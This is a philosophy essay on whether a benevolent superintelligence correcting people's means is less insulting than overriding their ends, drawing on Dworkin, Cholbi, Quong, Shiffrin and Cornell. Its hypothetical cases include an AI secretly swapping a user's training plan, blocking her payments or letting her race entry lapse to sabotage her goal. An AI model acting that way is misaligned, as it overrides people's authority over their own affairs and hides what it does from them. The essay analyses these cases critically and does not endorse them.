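# Means paternalism by a superintelligence: is it less insulting to correct people's mistakes about how to reach their own ends?

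## Kinds of paternalism and the charge of insult

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Governments practise it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets, or close a beach to swimmers because no lifeguard is on duty. Private individuals and institutions practise it too, as when a doctor keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient, a husband hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife, or a philosophy department makes its students take logic. Philosophers have argued about such acts since at least John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and few now take an extreme position. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* (2016), observes that even the firmest opponents call paternalism only presumptively wrong, and that many people who resent interference are content with seatbelt laws.

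Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it is insulting, and some of them add that correcting how a person pursues a goal is less insulting than overriding the goal. Among humans, this second claim applies to a limited range of cases, because nobody knows enough about other people's affairs to catch most of their mistakes. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, might catch nearly all of them. Even if it were also benevolent, which would remove worries about selfish motives, the worry that its corrections are disrespectful would remain.

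### Three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, where he sets out three conditions for one party to act paternalistically towards another.

The first condition is that the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy. A helmet law does this openly, while a doctor who withholds facts that the patient has a right to know does it less openly. Dworkin calls this the trickiest condition to capture. He gives the case of a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend in the child's interest. This looks much like paternalism, but it is hard to name a liberty that the father took away, because the child had no legal claim to the money.

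Second, the paternalist acts without the other person's consent. This is a weaker requirement than acting against a refusal, since the person may not know about the action at all. Begon reports an example from the philosopher Daniel Groll in which a doctor fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery, and so operates before the patient wakes. The doctor acts paternalistically by not waiting to ask, even though the patient might well have agreed.

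The last condition is that the paternalist acts only because they believe the act will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good. Closing the unguarded beach for the swimmers' sake meets this condition, but stopping a factory from polluting the water does not, because that ban protects people other than the polluter. The word "only" makes the condition hard to apply when motives are mixed, as when legislators pass a law for paternalistic reasons although other reasons would have been enough. The word "values" matters more here, because it means an act can be paternalistic even when it promotes a goal the other person shares.

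None of this makes paternalism wrong by definition. Dworkin prefers to define the term without moral vocabulary, but admits that this may not be wholly possible, because deciding whether a patient has a right to some piece of information is already a moral judgement.

### Means and ends, soft and hard

Means paternalism interferes only with how a person pursues an end, because the chosen way is likely to defeat it. Ends paternalism interferes because the paternalist judges the end itself mistaken. Dworkin calls the first kind weak and the second strong. In his examples, a weak paternalist may force people to wear seatbelts if they really prefer safety to convenience. Only a strong paternalist may insist on a helmet for a motorcyclist who really prefers the feel of the wind to greater safety.

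In Dworkin's other case, a man is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. He is mistaken about the facts, so a means paternalist may restrain him. If he instead wants to jump because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, any mistake he is making is about values, and someone who accepts only means paternalism has to let him jump. Most people would probably want to stop him in both versions, which suggests that few of them accept only means paternalism.

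Still, the restriction to means is clearly appealing, and much policy writing relies on it. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forbidding anything. His model is the GPS device, which helps drivers get where they already want to go, and his test for a good nudge is that it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The philosopher Sarah Conly disagrees sharply with Sunstein about force, defending outright bans, which he mostly does not. But according to Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism*, Conly too wants interference only where people have chosen means that will not get them to their ultimate ends.

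A separate distinction, between soft and hard paternalism, concerns the state of the person who chooses. Soft paternalism is the view that one may interfere only where a choice is not, or may not be, informed and voluntary. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) puts the test as whether the person chose in a "substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalism is the view that one may sometimes interfere even where the choice is both informed and voluntary. According to a list that Begon takes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, a choice can fall short of this standard because of coercion, ignorance of the facts, a disturbed emotional state, bad reasoning or lack of thought.

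Writers mix up these terms. Begon notes that some use "soft" for helping people reach goals they have set themselves, which is means paternalism. The confusion is understandable, since a false belief about means is one of the most common ways for a choice to be uninformed. But whether the paternalist objects to a person's means or ends is a separate question from how well the person was choosing. Dworkin's cases, with a few details added, cover all four combinations.

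| | The choice is uninformed or involuntary | The choice is informed and voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with means | A man believes that he will float down from a window. A passer-by holds him back. | A driver prefers safety to convenience and knows the risks, but leaves the seatbelt off. The law makes the driver wear it. |
| Interference with ends | A man in a fever decides that nothing matters except spontaneity, and heads for the window. A nurse who thinks this a worthless aim stops him. | A motorcyclist knows the risks and prefers the wind. The law imposes a helmet. |

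A soft paternalist may restrain the man who expects to float, but must leave alone the driver who knows the risk. A means paternalist who also accepts hard paternalism would make that driver wear a seat belt. The positions are reversed for the feverish man. A soft paternalist may keep him from the window until the fever passes, while someone who may correct only means, and who accepts his present aim, has no grounds to stop him.

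One could reply that the driver's choice cannot be fully voluntary, because someone who wants safety and knows the risk would leave the belt off only through inattention or weakness of will. The reply has some force, but if it were true of every such driver, the top right cell would be empty and its cases would count as soft paternalism instead.

The bottom left cell is contested as well. Ben-Moshe describes Mr. R., a rider paralysed from the neck down by a fall. A few days after the accident, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. But two years earlier, with such an accident in mind, he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks that Mr. R. is not himself and that the doctors should refuse. Mr. R. has full capacity to decide by the usual tests, so refusing him is hard paternalism about an end. Ben-Moshe argues that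 a choice at odds with a person's deepest values is not fully that person's own, and that one could reasonably extend soft paternalism to cover such cases. The argument depends on the idea of a true or ideal self, and Ben-Moshe concedes that other people may find it hard to identify that self.

The overlap between the distinctions can mislead even careful writers. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, defines both pairs separately, but then attributes soft paternalism's milder reputation to its concern with means, and hard paternalism's worse reputation to its interference with ends that people have rationally chosen. This explanation fits the man who expects to float and the motorcyclist, but not the knowing driver, whose end the seatbelt law serves.

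### How a benefit can insult

Two familiar objections to paternalism, both of which Arneson lists, are that it does more harm than good in the long run and that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. Disrespect accounts instead hold that paternalism is wrong because it insults, demeans or shows mistrust of the person as a rational agent. On these accounts, it can wrong even someone it benefits, because of what it implies about that person's judgement. Seana Shiffrin, Jonathan Quong, Daniel Groll, Nicolas Cornell and Michael Cholbi have all defended views of this kind, but they differ over where the disrespect lies. Some locate it in the paternalist's motive or low estimate of the other person. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, locates it in what the act expresses, namely that the actor knows better. Cholbi holds that the insult follows from the intrusion into another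 person's agency.

*What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox 2019) gives an example that makes the charge of insult plausible. Angus has decided to quit smoking. His brother Malcolm has seen him fail before, and knows that he usually relapses when he sees his favourite brand. So first thing every morning, Malcolm buys every carton in the local shops. He violates no right or liberty of Angus's. If anything, he adds to Angus's freedom, since Angus wants to quit and is now more likely to succeed. But Malcolm never talks to Angus about it. He treats his brother like a child, and it is easy to imagine Angus being furious when he finds out, even though he is now healthy and smoke-free.

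Malcolm interferes only with means. If Angus has a complaint, then sharing a person's goal is not enough to avoid insulting that person.

Fox accepts that Angus's kind of complaint is real but denies that it is unique to paternalism. In Fox's view, a burglar who steals a television insults its owner in the same way, by treating the owner as a person who does not count. Fox adds that a paternalist's concern for the other person softens the insult, whereas most of the recent literature treats the insult as unusually grave. Peter de Marneffe, as summarised by Begon, points out that governments routinely substitute their own judgement for their citizens', for instance when they set speed limits. De Marneffe also asks why it should insult people to hear that their reasoning is imperfect, since everyone's reasoning is imperfect.

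The philosopher David Enoch raises a further objection. He argues that nobody wrongs another person merely by believing what the evidence supports. If the evidence shows that Angus will probably give in, Malcolm may believe it, but he wrongs Angus when he acts on that belief in a matter that is Angus's to decide. A superintelligence would rate its own judgement above any human's, and by assumption it would nearly always be right to. If accurate beliefs counted as disrespect, the machine would be guilty of it before doing anything, so the charge has to concern how the machine uses what it knows.

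### Nora's three choices

In an invented case, Nora wants to run a marathon, protect a weak knee and save for a house. She follows a training plan based on the false claim that hard running every day strengthens a weak knee. She pays more for her shoes than another shop charges for the same pair. She also runs without a watch because she likes it that way, although a watch would help her keep an even pace. A superintelligence sees all three facts.

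The training plan is a means mistake, meaning a choice that serves the chooser's own ends worse than another available choice would. Nora would drop the plan if she knew the truth about it, so her case is roughly like that of the man at the window when he expects to float, though she has much less to lose. The shoes are also a means mistake, but a less serious one, because they don't put her knee at risk and only leave her a little less money for the house.

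Nora's choice to run without a watch is harder to classify. She knows what a watch is for and doesn't want one. Running unmeasured seems to be part of what she wants from running, much as the wind is part of what the motorcyclist wants from riding. A machine that looked only at her finishing time would count the missing watch as one more mistake.

Correction here means any act meant to bring a choice into line with the chooser's ends. The superintelligence could tell Nora that the claim about knees is false, quietly replace the plan on her phone with a better one, or block the payment for the shoes. Telling her is probably not paternalism on Dworkin's definition; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about warning labels on cigarettes, which do not interfere with the smoker's liberty or autonomy. Secretly replacing the plan is different, since Nora cannot have agreed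 to something she does not know about. Blocking the payment is the clearest case of paternalism, because it overrules her decision.

A friend might notice the mistake in Nora's training plan and mention it, but would miss the shoes, the slightly wrong insurance policy, the slow route to work and the loan at a poor rate. The superintelligence notices them all. Each time it steps in, it can truthfully tell Nora that it is only helping her get what she already wants, and in hindsight she would very likely agree that she was better off. If correcting someone's choice of means is only slightly insulting, may the superintelligence correct every mistake of this kind?

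## Why correcting means might insult less than overriding ends

Cholbi makes the most developed case that correcting people's means insults them less than overriding their ends. Most people accept that a large enough benefit can justify a paternalistic act. Cholbi thinks we must also weigh how much the act intrudes on the person, because two acts that do equal good can intrude to very different degrees. For example, someone who wants a friend to be thriftier might refuse birthday presents from that friend, or might disable the pop-up adverts on the friend's computer that set off bouts of spending. Both could save the same amount of money, but the second intrudes more on the friend's decisions.

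### Three powers and three lies

To measure the intrusion, Cholbi divides practical reasoning into three powers, which he adapts from a passage in Mill's *On Liberty* about what people need in order to choose their own plan of life.

The power of recognition is the capacity to see an end as worth considering. It works more like perception than like choice. Cholbi borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which someone wants to turn on every radio they find. Most people see nothing good in doing this, so they never consider it as an option. The power of discrimination is the capacity to weigh the ends one recognizes and choose among them. The power of satisfaction is the capacity to find and carry out the means to a chosen end. It includes self-control as well as know-how, so a dieter who cannot resist cake and a dieter who wrongly thinks cake is good for dieters both fall short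 in this power.

Cholbi's main example is a mother who has recovered from alcoholism. She knows that children of alcoholics are more likely to become problem drinkers, and she wants her adult son not to drink, for his own sake. She could try to stop him from ever seeing drinking as an option by taking him only to restaurants that don't serve alcohol, changing the channel when an alcohol advert comes on, and meddling in his friendships so that none of his friends drink. That would interfere with his power of recognition. She could instead let him think about drinking but exaggerate the dangers, which would interfere with his power of discrimination. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide that a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him to a bar, which would interfere only with his power of satisfaction.

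Cholbi has the mother deceive her son in all three versions so that the dishonesty stays roughly constant and any remaining difference in how bad they seem comes from the paternalism. He ranks the censorship as the worst, followed by the exaggeration and then the hidden phone call. Means paternalists usually interfere with the power of satisfaction, while ends paternalists are more willing to interfere with the other two powers. If the ranking is right, it explains why means paternalism usually seems milder.

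### Two arguments for the ranking

Cholbi's first argument is about identity. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Paternalism is wrong because, and to the degree that, the paternalist takes over the powers with which people work out what they value and so who they are.
2. Each power sets the task for the next. The options a person recognises limit what they can choose, and what they choose determines what would count as carrying it out.
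3. Someone who interferes with recognition therefore redirects all three powers, and someone who interferes with discrimination redirects two. Someone who interferes with satisfaction redirects only that one.
4. How to satisfy a settled end is essentially the same problem for anyone who has that end and the same resources and constraints.
5. So interfering with satisfaction takes over the least of who a person is.

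The fourth step matters most for means paternalism. Once the son has decided to stay sober, the problem of avoiding bars isn't distinctively his, since any sober person with such a friend would face it. Nora's training plan is similar, because whether running hard every day strengthens a weak knee has the same answer for every runner with that kind of knee. But whether a marathon is worth some risk to the knee depends on Nora, and a machine that settled it for her would be deciding part of what her life is about.

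The hidden phone call does not fit the argument perfectly, because the son never hears about the invitation and so cannot turn it down, or go along and drink lemonade. This looks like the censorship on a smaller scale. Cholbi accepts that one act can interfere with more than one power, and he grants a referee's point that interference with recognition and interference with satisfaction both work by rearranging the world around the person. He could reply that the son has already decided the question that matters, whether to drink. But the son has other ends too, and one of them may be to see his friend. If so, his mother served one end by frustrating another. Corrections that affect only a single end may be rarer than the example suggests.

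The second argument is about mistrust:

1. People want others to trust them to run their own affairs, and their standing as equals depends partly on that trust.
2. The more mistrust of a person's reasoning an act shows, the worse it is as paternalism.
3. A mother who censors shows deep mistrust, because she will not risk letting her son think about drinking at all. If she exaggerates, she lets him think about it but does not trust him to weigh the truth, which is moderate mistrust. If she hides the call, she trusts him to decide on accurate information whether to drink, and doubts only that he will stick to his decision. Cholbi calls this modest mistrust.
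4. So interference with satisfaction is the least objectionable of the three.

The son may deserve the mistrust, but Cholbi answers that anyone who can reason can also reason badly, so respect that disappeared at every error would not be respect for reasoning agents. People should therefore discount some of what they know about one another's competence, which the philosopher Ian Carter calls opacity respect. On this view, a superintelligence could not cancel the insult by being right. There would still be a modest moral objection to each correction of means, which a benefit would have to outweigh. Saving Nora's knee probably does, but saving her a little money on shoes may not, depending on how the machine goes about it.

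### What the ranking leaves out

Cholbi limits the ranking in three ways, each of which matters more for a machine that corrects thousands of choices than for a mother worried about a single choice.

The ranking compares only interferences with the same end. Cholbi points out that people may object much more strongly to being hindered from attending the church of their choice than to being hindered from buying their favourite pasta, although both acts interfere with satisfaction. Nor does the ranking show that keeping someone from church is a smaller wrong than misleading them about the merits of the pasta. A superintelligence could not defend its whole record by saying that it had interfered only with means.

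The ranking also covers only how wrong an act is because it is paternalistic. Tying someone to a chair to keep them from eating a dessert interferes with satisfaction, and lying to them about how good it tastes interferes with discrimination. The lie is worse as paternalism, but tying them up may well be worse overall.

The third limit is that the ranking is based only on the mistrust an act shows, not on the mistrust the paternalist feels. A mother might privately think her son unfit to decide anything about alcohol, but only hide a phone call. Cholbi thinks this restraint counts in her favour. He writes that, other things being equal, a paternalist has a duty to interfere with the less fundamental power even when he also mistrusts a more fundamental one.

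An example in Cholbi's *Identity Threat* illustrates an awkward consequence of this. Tina thinks her younger sister Ursula always takes the easy road in her education, and wants her to go to the demanding Cachet University, not Middling University. In one version, Tina throws away Middling's brochures and changes the subject whenever anyone mentions the place. In another, she exaggerates how good the nightlife is near Cachet. In the last, Ursula has decided she prefers Middling but is applying to both, and Tina, who has offered to post the applications, makes sure the one to Middling arrives after the deadline. Cholbi ranks the late application as the least objectionable, because it interferes only with satisfaction, and says Tina should prefer it if all else is equal.

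But in the two cases of interference with satisfaction, the mother who hid the phone call was helping her son do what he had decided to do, while Tina stops Ursula from doing what she has decided to do. Both acts fall into the mildest class because both come between a choice and its result, so that class includes sabotage of a person's ends as well as help with them. Cholbi describes Middling as the option that Ursula has chosen, and part of Tina's complaint is that Ursula prefers less demanding study. This counts against treating Tina as a means paternalist by redescribing Ursula's end as a good education and Middling as a poor means to it.

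It is also doubtful that the late application is the mildest of the three. It leaves Ursula no choice, whereas if Tina exaggerates the nightlife, Ursula can still look into it and choose Middling anyway. Cholbi could attribute this difference to a separate wrong, since Tina also breaks a promise to post the letter. But then the example no longer isolates the paternalism, as the matched lies in the alcohol case were supposed to do.

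Suppose a superintelligence thinks Nora should not run marathons at all. It could exaggerate the risk of injury, or it could let her entry form miss the deadline. On Cholbi's ranking, letting the form miss the deadline is the milder paternalism, and the superintelligence's low opinion of her goal makes no difference to the ranking. An agent that distrusts people's ends can therefore interfere only with their means and still rank as milder.

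The natural fix is to count correcting someone's means as less insulting only when the paternalist accepts the person's end and is trying to serve it. This fits the definition of means paternalism and probably explains why the hidden phone call seems forgivable. But the degree of insult then depends on the paternalist's aim, and Nora cannot tell from a missed deadline whether the machine was sabotaging her race or protecting her savings from the entry fee.

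### Where other accounts put the insult

Other disrespect accounts give less support than one might expect to the view that correcting people's means is less insulting than overriding their ends. Quong holds that paternalism denies or diminishes a person's moral status as a free and equal citizen. He draws on John Rawls's idea that citizens have a capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Pursuing such a conception largely consists of finding and using means. If it insults people to treat them as unable to run their own lives, then doubting their ability to pursue a conception of the good seems as insulting as doubting their ability to form one.

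Quong's definition does suggest a different reason why some corrections might insult less. As Fox quotes it, the paternalist must be acting on a negative judgement about whether the other person could manage the situation, "assuming B has the relevant information". A passer-by who restrains the man at the window need not doubt his ability to act sensibly once he knows that people do not float. The same goes for Nora and the false claim about knees. These corrections may not be paternalistic in Quong's sense. Malcolm's cigarette buying clearly is, because Angus already has the relevant information and Malcolm doubts Angus's willpower. Quong's definition therefore treats missing information differently from weak will or poor reasoning, although Cholbi's power of satisfaction covers all three. A superintelligence that corrected people's biases as well as their false beliefs would often be acting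 paternalistically in Quong's sense.

Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, objects to Quong's argument as a whole. Turner argues that judging someone to have made an error in using an ability doesn't imply that they lack it, and that equal moral status never required equal skill in making decisions. This seems right, but it doesn't show that correcting means is less insulting than overriding ends. If acting on a negative judgement doesn't affect a person's moral status, that holds whether the judgement is about their means or their ends. Turner does allow that such treatment can lower someone's social status, meaning how other people regard them. A machine that corrected people in public could harm them in this way, even if it only corrected their means.

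Shiffrin's account gives the least support to the idea that correcting means is less insulting. In her view, a paternalist may claim either to know better than the other person or to be better at implementing what that person has authority to do, and the second claim is about means. In one of her examples, which Fox retells, an audience member at a philosophy talk is asking an excellent question badly. Another philosopher, afraid that the speaker will never address it, interrupts and asks it clearly. The two share exactly the same end, and the interruption achieves it. The first questioner still has a serious grievance, because he had the floor and it was his question to ask. Shiffrin counts the interruption as paternalism. Fox agrees that it is an insult but not that it is paternalism, since the interrupter may care only about the question.

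Shiffrin's list of what a paternalist fails to respect includes a person's capacity to judge, their capacity to act, and their right to control matters that are legitimately theirs. Interfering only with someone's means might insult them less than overriding their ends because it might disrespect fewer of these. But the right to control one's own affairs is at stake in both cases, and the example of the interrupted question suggests that violating this right can be a serious insult by itself.

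Cornell leaves more room, though again not by distinguishing means from ends. He thinks paternalism is objectionable when it implies general superiority, but that more limited claims are compatible with respect. A spouse can hide the biscuits, implying "Baked goods are your great vice", because a good marriage supplies a background of respect. A fellow smoker can interfere with a friend's smoking more easily than a non-smoker can, since the interference does not suggest that one of them is generally wiser. A stranger who points out that someone is overweight insults them even if the remark is true. A superintelligence is badly placed on each of these points. It does not share the person's weakness, and it really is generally superior, even if a single correction need not imply that.

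Correcting Nora's choice of running shoes might still qualify for another exception. Cornell argues that what an act expresses depends partly on what justifications are available for it. When a government moves the clocks forward in spring, it gets people out of bed earlier for their own benefit, but it doesn't imply that they judge badly, because most of them could not change their working hours alone. A machine could justify correcting Nora's choice in a similar way, since no person has time to compare prices in every shop. That reason doesn't single her out or question her judgement. Such a reason would be much harder to find for overriding her wish to run. So Cornell's theory can count some corrections of means as less insulting, namely those that make up for limits everybody has. This extends his argument beyond the cases he discusses, but the result is close to Quong's exception for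 missing information.

Cornell's theory also has trouble with hidden corrections. Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, describes a government with a reputation for leaving people alone that bans smoking in public places for the smokers' own good. It keeps its reasons obscure, so everyone assumes it is protecting non-smokers. The ban does not express the idea that the government knows better, so on Cornell's theory it is not paternalistic. If that were correct, a machine could remove the insult by hiding its reasons well enough. Cholbi can avoid this result because, on his account, a hidden intrusion is still an intrusion.

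Another possibility is that correcting people is less insulting whenever they are mistaken by their own standards, whether about means or ends. Ben-Moshe calls interference "internal" when the standard comes from the person's own true or ideal self, and "external" when it comes from elsewhere, such as society's values. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is false is an external paternalist. Doctors who keep Mr. R. on his ventilator because of what he has long valued are internal paternalists, although they override what he now says he wants. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify because it protects what a person really values. If he is right, some interference with ends could be no more insulting than correcting means. But a superintelligence could then claim to be doing much more on people's behalf.

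### The case for the opposite ranking

One could also reverse Cholbi's ranking and argue that correcting people's means is more insulting, because it implies that they are incompetent, while disputing their ends treats them as equals in an argument. People often disagree about ends without thinking one another stupid. A doctor who tells the motorcyclist that the wind in his hair is not worth a head injury takes his preference seriously enough to argue with it. A doctor who tells a patient that she has been taking her pills at the wrong time every day for a year implies that she has failed at a simple task in her own interest.

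No full published defence of this view seems to exist. The closest is a footnote in which Cornell discusses paternalism aimed at weak willpower. He writes that such paternalism expresses less that people are ignorant of what is good for them than that they are "dysfunctional as an agent". He does not say which message is worse, but the second sounds harsher. Cholbi's identity argument also lends the view some support, though unintentionally. If finding the means to a settled end is the same problem for everybody, someone who fails at it has failed at something anybody with the same resources should be able to do.

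The view that correcting means is more insulting than overriding ends gets some of its appeal from an uneven comparison. A doctor who argues with a motorcyclist about his ends overrides nothing, but a legislature that makes him wear a helmet does not wait for his agreement. If one compares advice with advice and force with force, disputes about ends lose most of their advantage. For example, a surgeon who gives a Jehovah's Witness a transfusion under anaesthetic has hardly treated the patient as an equal in an argument.

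Still, there is some truth in the opposite ranking, on which correcting means insults more than overriding ends. When Malcolm buys up the cigarettes, he implies that his brother Angus cannot keep his own resolution. Angus might find that more belittling than being told he was wrong to want to smoke, and perhaps more belittling than an outright ban. "Insult" covers both how much of someone's life another person takes over and how low an opinion of them the act conveys. Cholbi's identity argument concerns the first, and the opposite ranking does not undermine it. His mistrust argument concerns the second. On that measure, the ranking seems uncertain whenever the fault is weak will or bad reasoning, because doubting someone's competence, even on a narrow matter, can humiliate them more than disagreeing broadly with them about what matters.

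### Whether care or habit removes the insult

A benevolent machine might appeal to its good intentions. Fox thinks care softens the insult because someone who acts for another person's sake at least recognises that the person matters. A burglar who gives the money to the poor has a partial excuse, but this does not soften the insult to the householder, because he did not rob the house for the householder's sake. An overprotective father who rushes to help a child who no longer needs it also has a partial excuse, but his child has a reason to feel less insulted.

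Fox's argument applies only if the agent cares about the particular person it interferes with. Fox describes an impartial utilitarian who travels around interfering with people to maximise total happiness, and who may make someone happier without caring about them as an individual. A superintelligence could be benevolent in the same way, and then, on Fox's argument, its benevolence would not make its interference less insulting. If it did care about Nora for her own sake, interference with her ends would become less insulting as well as interference with her means, so the argument would not favour Cholbi's ranking in particular.

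The best reply to Fox is that care may be part of the offence. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, reports Groll's view that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. If they have this right, someone who interferes out of pure concern violates it, and more concern would not help. Sheintul denies that they have it. Even if they don't, paternalism can, as Fox concedes, be especially damaging between people who care about each other, because the person being helped may start to suspect that pity has replaced respect. Fox treats this as harm to the relationship and not as a greater insult, but it still counts against interfering.

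Jason Hanna makes a more radical challenge in a book-length defence of paternalism, arguing that nothing about it is distinctively objectionable. Cohen's review of the book, also titled *In Our Best Interest*, reports several of Hanna's objections to the insult view. One is that people get used to paternalistic laws. If seatbelt laws ever insulted anyone, almost nobody feels insulted now, and a serious moral objection should not depend on how recently a law was passed. The best reply draws on Fox, who follows David Archard in holding that whether something is an insult depends on whether it would be reasonable to take offence, not on whether anyone does. People who grew up with a superintelligence might stop minding its corrections, but that would not make the corrections respectful.

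Hanna also argues that a paternalist can accept that people are able to form and pursue a conception of the good, and doubt only that they will reliably decide prudently. People act on such doubts constantly. Professors make adult students hand in drafts before the final paper, and pharmacists control access to some medicines. A defender of the insult view can accept that these rules are slightly insulting but that their benefits outweigh the insult, as Cholbi's account allows. Cohen is willing to go further and say that some familiar rules may lack a good paternalistic justification, so that many liberals oppose paternalism less consistently than they suppose.

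Hanna's remaining objection is that laws against injustice would be just as insulting, since they imply that people cannot be trusted to behave justly. If so, the insult is not special to paternalism. But a law against theft can be justified as protecting victims, whatever the thief's competence, while a law that protects people only from themselves has no such justification. This reply works best for a theory like Cornell's, on which the justifications available for an act affect what it expresses.

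Cohen's main answer to Hanna, which follows the philosopher William Glod, is that someone can reasonably want to make her own choices and live with the results. She does not want to fail, but she would rather be free to fail than have others arrange her success, and this preference is part of her idea of a good life. Hanna's view that intervention is permissible when it best serves a person's interests and wrongs nobody else leaves too little room for that idea. Means paternalism has the same problem, because a superintelligence that corrected how she pursued all her other goals would defeat her goal of making her own choices.

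## Where a mistake about means stops and a different aim begins

A paternalist who corrects only means has to tell a poor means from an unusual end. This is hard partly because nobody can see into another person's mind, and whether a superintelligence could infer people's aims from their behaviour is a separate question. Even if the superintelligence knew everything about Nora's mind, including the strength of every belief and wish and how she would react to any news, it would still have to sort her choices. Some would be plain mistakes about means, but for others there might be no fact about whether she was pursuing one aim badly or a slightly different aim well.

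### Errors that leave the end alone

The clearest case of a mistake about means is a false belief about cause and effect, such as Nora's belief that hard running helps her knee. If she learned the truth, she would change her training but still want the same things. As a rough test, a choice is a pure means mistake if removing the error would change the choice but not the person's ends.

Planning errors usually pass this test too. Suppose Nora's salary arrives on the third of each month, her transfer to the house fund goes out on the first, and the bank charges her for the overdraft in between. She knows all three facts but has never put them together. She gets nothing she wants from the arrangement and would move the transfer as soon as she noticed the problem.

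The expensive shoes are similar, but only if price is the sole difference between the shops. If Nora likes the owner of the more expensive shop and wants him to stay in business, she may not be making a mistake. Most choices serve several ends, so even in the clearest cases the machine has to check the choice against all of Nora's ends, not only the one that first made it look wrong.

### Weak will and the weight of each end

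On Monday, Nora decides to put €200 into the house fund. On Friday night she spends it on concert tickets, knowing what this does to her savings. Cholbi would class this as a failure about means, since his concept of the power of satisfaction includes self-control. But one could also say that on Friday she wanted the concert more than the savings, and that anyone who stopped her would be favouring her earlier preference over her current one. Le Grand (2020), defending means paternalism in *Some challenges to the new paternalism*, answers this kind of objection, namely that means paternalism favours people's future preferences over their current ones.

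Complete knowledge of Nora's mind would settle some of these cases. If she thinks of the tickets as a lapse even while she is buying them, she has the same aim on both days and has only failed to carry it out. If she sincerely changes her mind on Friday and changes it back on Monday, further facts about her psychology won't show which day's aim should count. Choosing the calmer or longer-lasting preference would be a judgement about value, which Nora might not share.

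It is harder still to say when a person has given one of her own ends the wrong weight. Nora cares about both the marathon and her knee, and the machine may think she is risking too much damage to her knee for the race. She might underestimate how long a knee injury lasts, which is a false belief. She might forget about the knee whenever she gets excited about the race, which is more like a planning error. Once she has the facts in view, any remaining disagreement is about how much the race is worth compared with the knee. A machine that corrects her on that point is ranking her ends for her, even if it uses only ends she already has.

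### Vague ends, and means that people value

An end can also be too vague to determine which means would serve it. Nora is saving for a house, but she hasn't decided whether that means a small flat in two years or a place with a garden in ten. A savings account that suits the first plan would be a poor choice for the second. Even a machine that knew her mind completely might not be able to tell which she wants, because she hasn't decided yet. If it picks the account that suits the flat, it has partly decided for her what she is saving for.

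AI models already fill such gaps. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people rely on language models for subjective personal questions, includes a test in which each model had to infer the user's goal before answering. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic assumed in 49–58% of cases that the user wanted a fast answer, while four smaller open-weight models assumed this in 0–8% of cases. The difference suggests that the assumption depended heavily on the model and not just on the user.

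Some means are also part of what a person wants. A taxi would get Nora to the finish line of the marathon much faster than running, but she isn't making a mistake by running, because running the distance is part of her goal. One way to identify such cases is to ask whether the person would feel she had lost something if she got the same result in another way. Nora's running without a watch is such a case, and her slow route to work may be another if it follows the river.

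A superintelligence that knew Nora's mind would see this, so it would find her running without a watch less puzzling than an outside observer would. Her choice would be puzzling again if she also wanted to finish in under four hours and cared only a little about running without a watch. Wearing one would then help with the first aim but frustrate the second, and the question would again be how much weight each deserves.

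### When the truth changes the end

Correcting a false belief can change a person's ends. Suppose Tom spends his weekends restoring an old boat because he believes his grandfather built it. He cares about the boat for its own sake. Then a machine finds the shipyard's records and tells him that his grandfather bought it from a stranger. This may give Tom a reason to stop caring about the boat, though it doesn't give him a better way to restore it.

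Tom's belief was a material mistake (a false belief or bias without which he would have chosen differently), but not a means mistake. Much of what people care about depends on beliefs like this, such as that a friend is loyal or that a scripture is true. A superintelligence that only removed misinformation could therefore change people's ends.

A means paternalist could reply that Tom has a deeper end, such as honouring his family, and that the boat was only a means to it. This is probably true if Tom would happily move on to a chest that his grandfather really did make. But the reply is too easy if the paternalist can always appeal to a deeper end, because almost anything people want looks like a means to a happy or worthwhile life. If only that final end counts, the motorcyclist who prefers the wind has merely chosen a poor means to happiness, and the paternalist can make him wear a helmet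 while claiming to respect all his ends.

Policy arguments sometimes stretch the idea of means in this way. Le Grand (2018) sets out the case for correcting people's errors of judgement about means, and lists policies that this reasoning has been used to justify. They include taxes and bans on smoking and drinking, but also subsidies for opera, museums and public broadcasting. Most smokers want to be healthy, and smoking defeats that end. It is much less clear what end people defeat by staying away from the opera, unless it is something as broad as a full cultural life, which many of them may never have aimed at.

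Le Grand and his co-author Bill New nevertheless accept paternalism only when it addresses a failure of judgement about means. Their book *Government Paternalism* treats a policy as paternalistic if it addresses a failure of someone's judgement and furthers that person's good. Acland (2018), in *The Case for Ends Paternalism*, argues that their own principles can also support interfering with ends. Rigorous social-science evidence might show that people choose ends they would prefer not to pursue if they had enough information or experience. In that case, and if some other conditions hold, interfering with the end could improve their lives by their own standards, which is the justification Le Grand and New give for interfering with means.

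Acland seems right that the principles apply to more than means. If it helps Nora to learn the truth about knees, it could help Tom to learn the truth about his boat. But "experience" is a riskier standard than "information", because experience can change people as well as inform them. Someone who has gone to the opera for ten years and someone who has avoided it for ten years may both report, from experience, that their own way of life was the better one.

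Ben-Moshe draws the line elsewhere, between internal and external paternalism. The test is whether the person could come to accept the authority of their true or ideal self by deliberating from the values they have now. A change caused by a blow to the head or a non-rational conversion does not count. Under this test, if Mr. R., the paralysed rider, talks his situation through over a long period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values.

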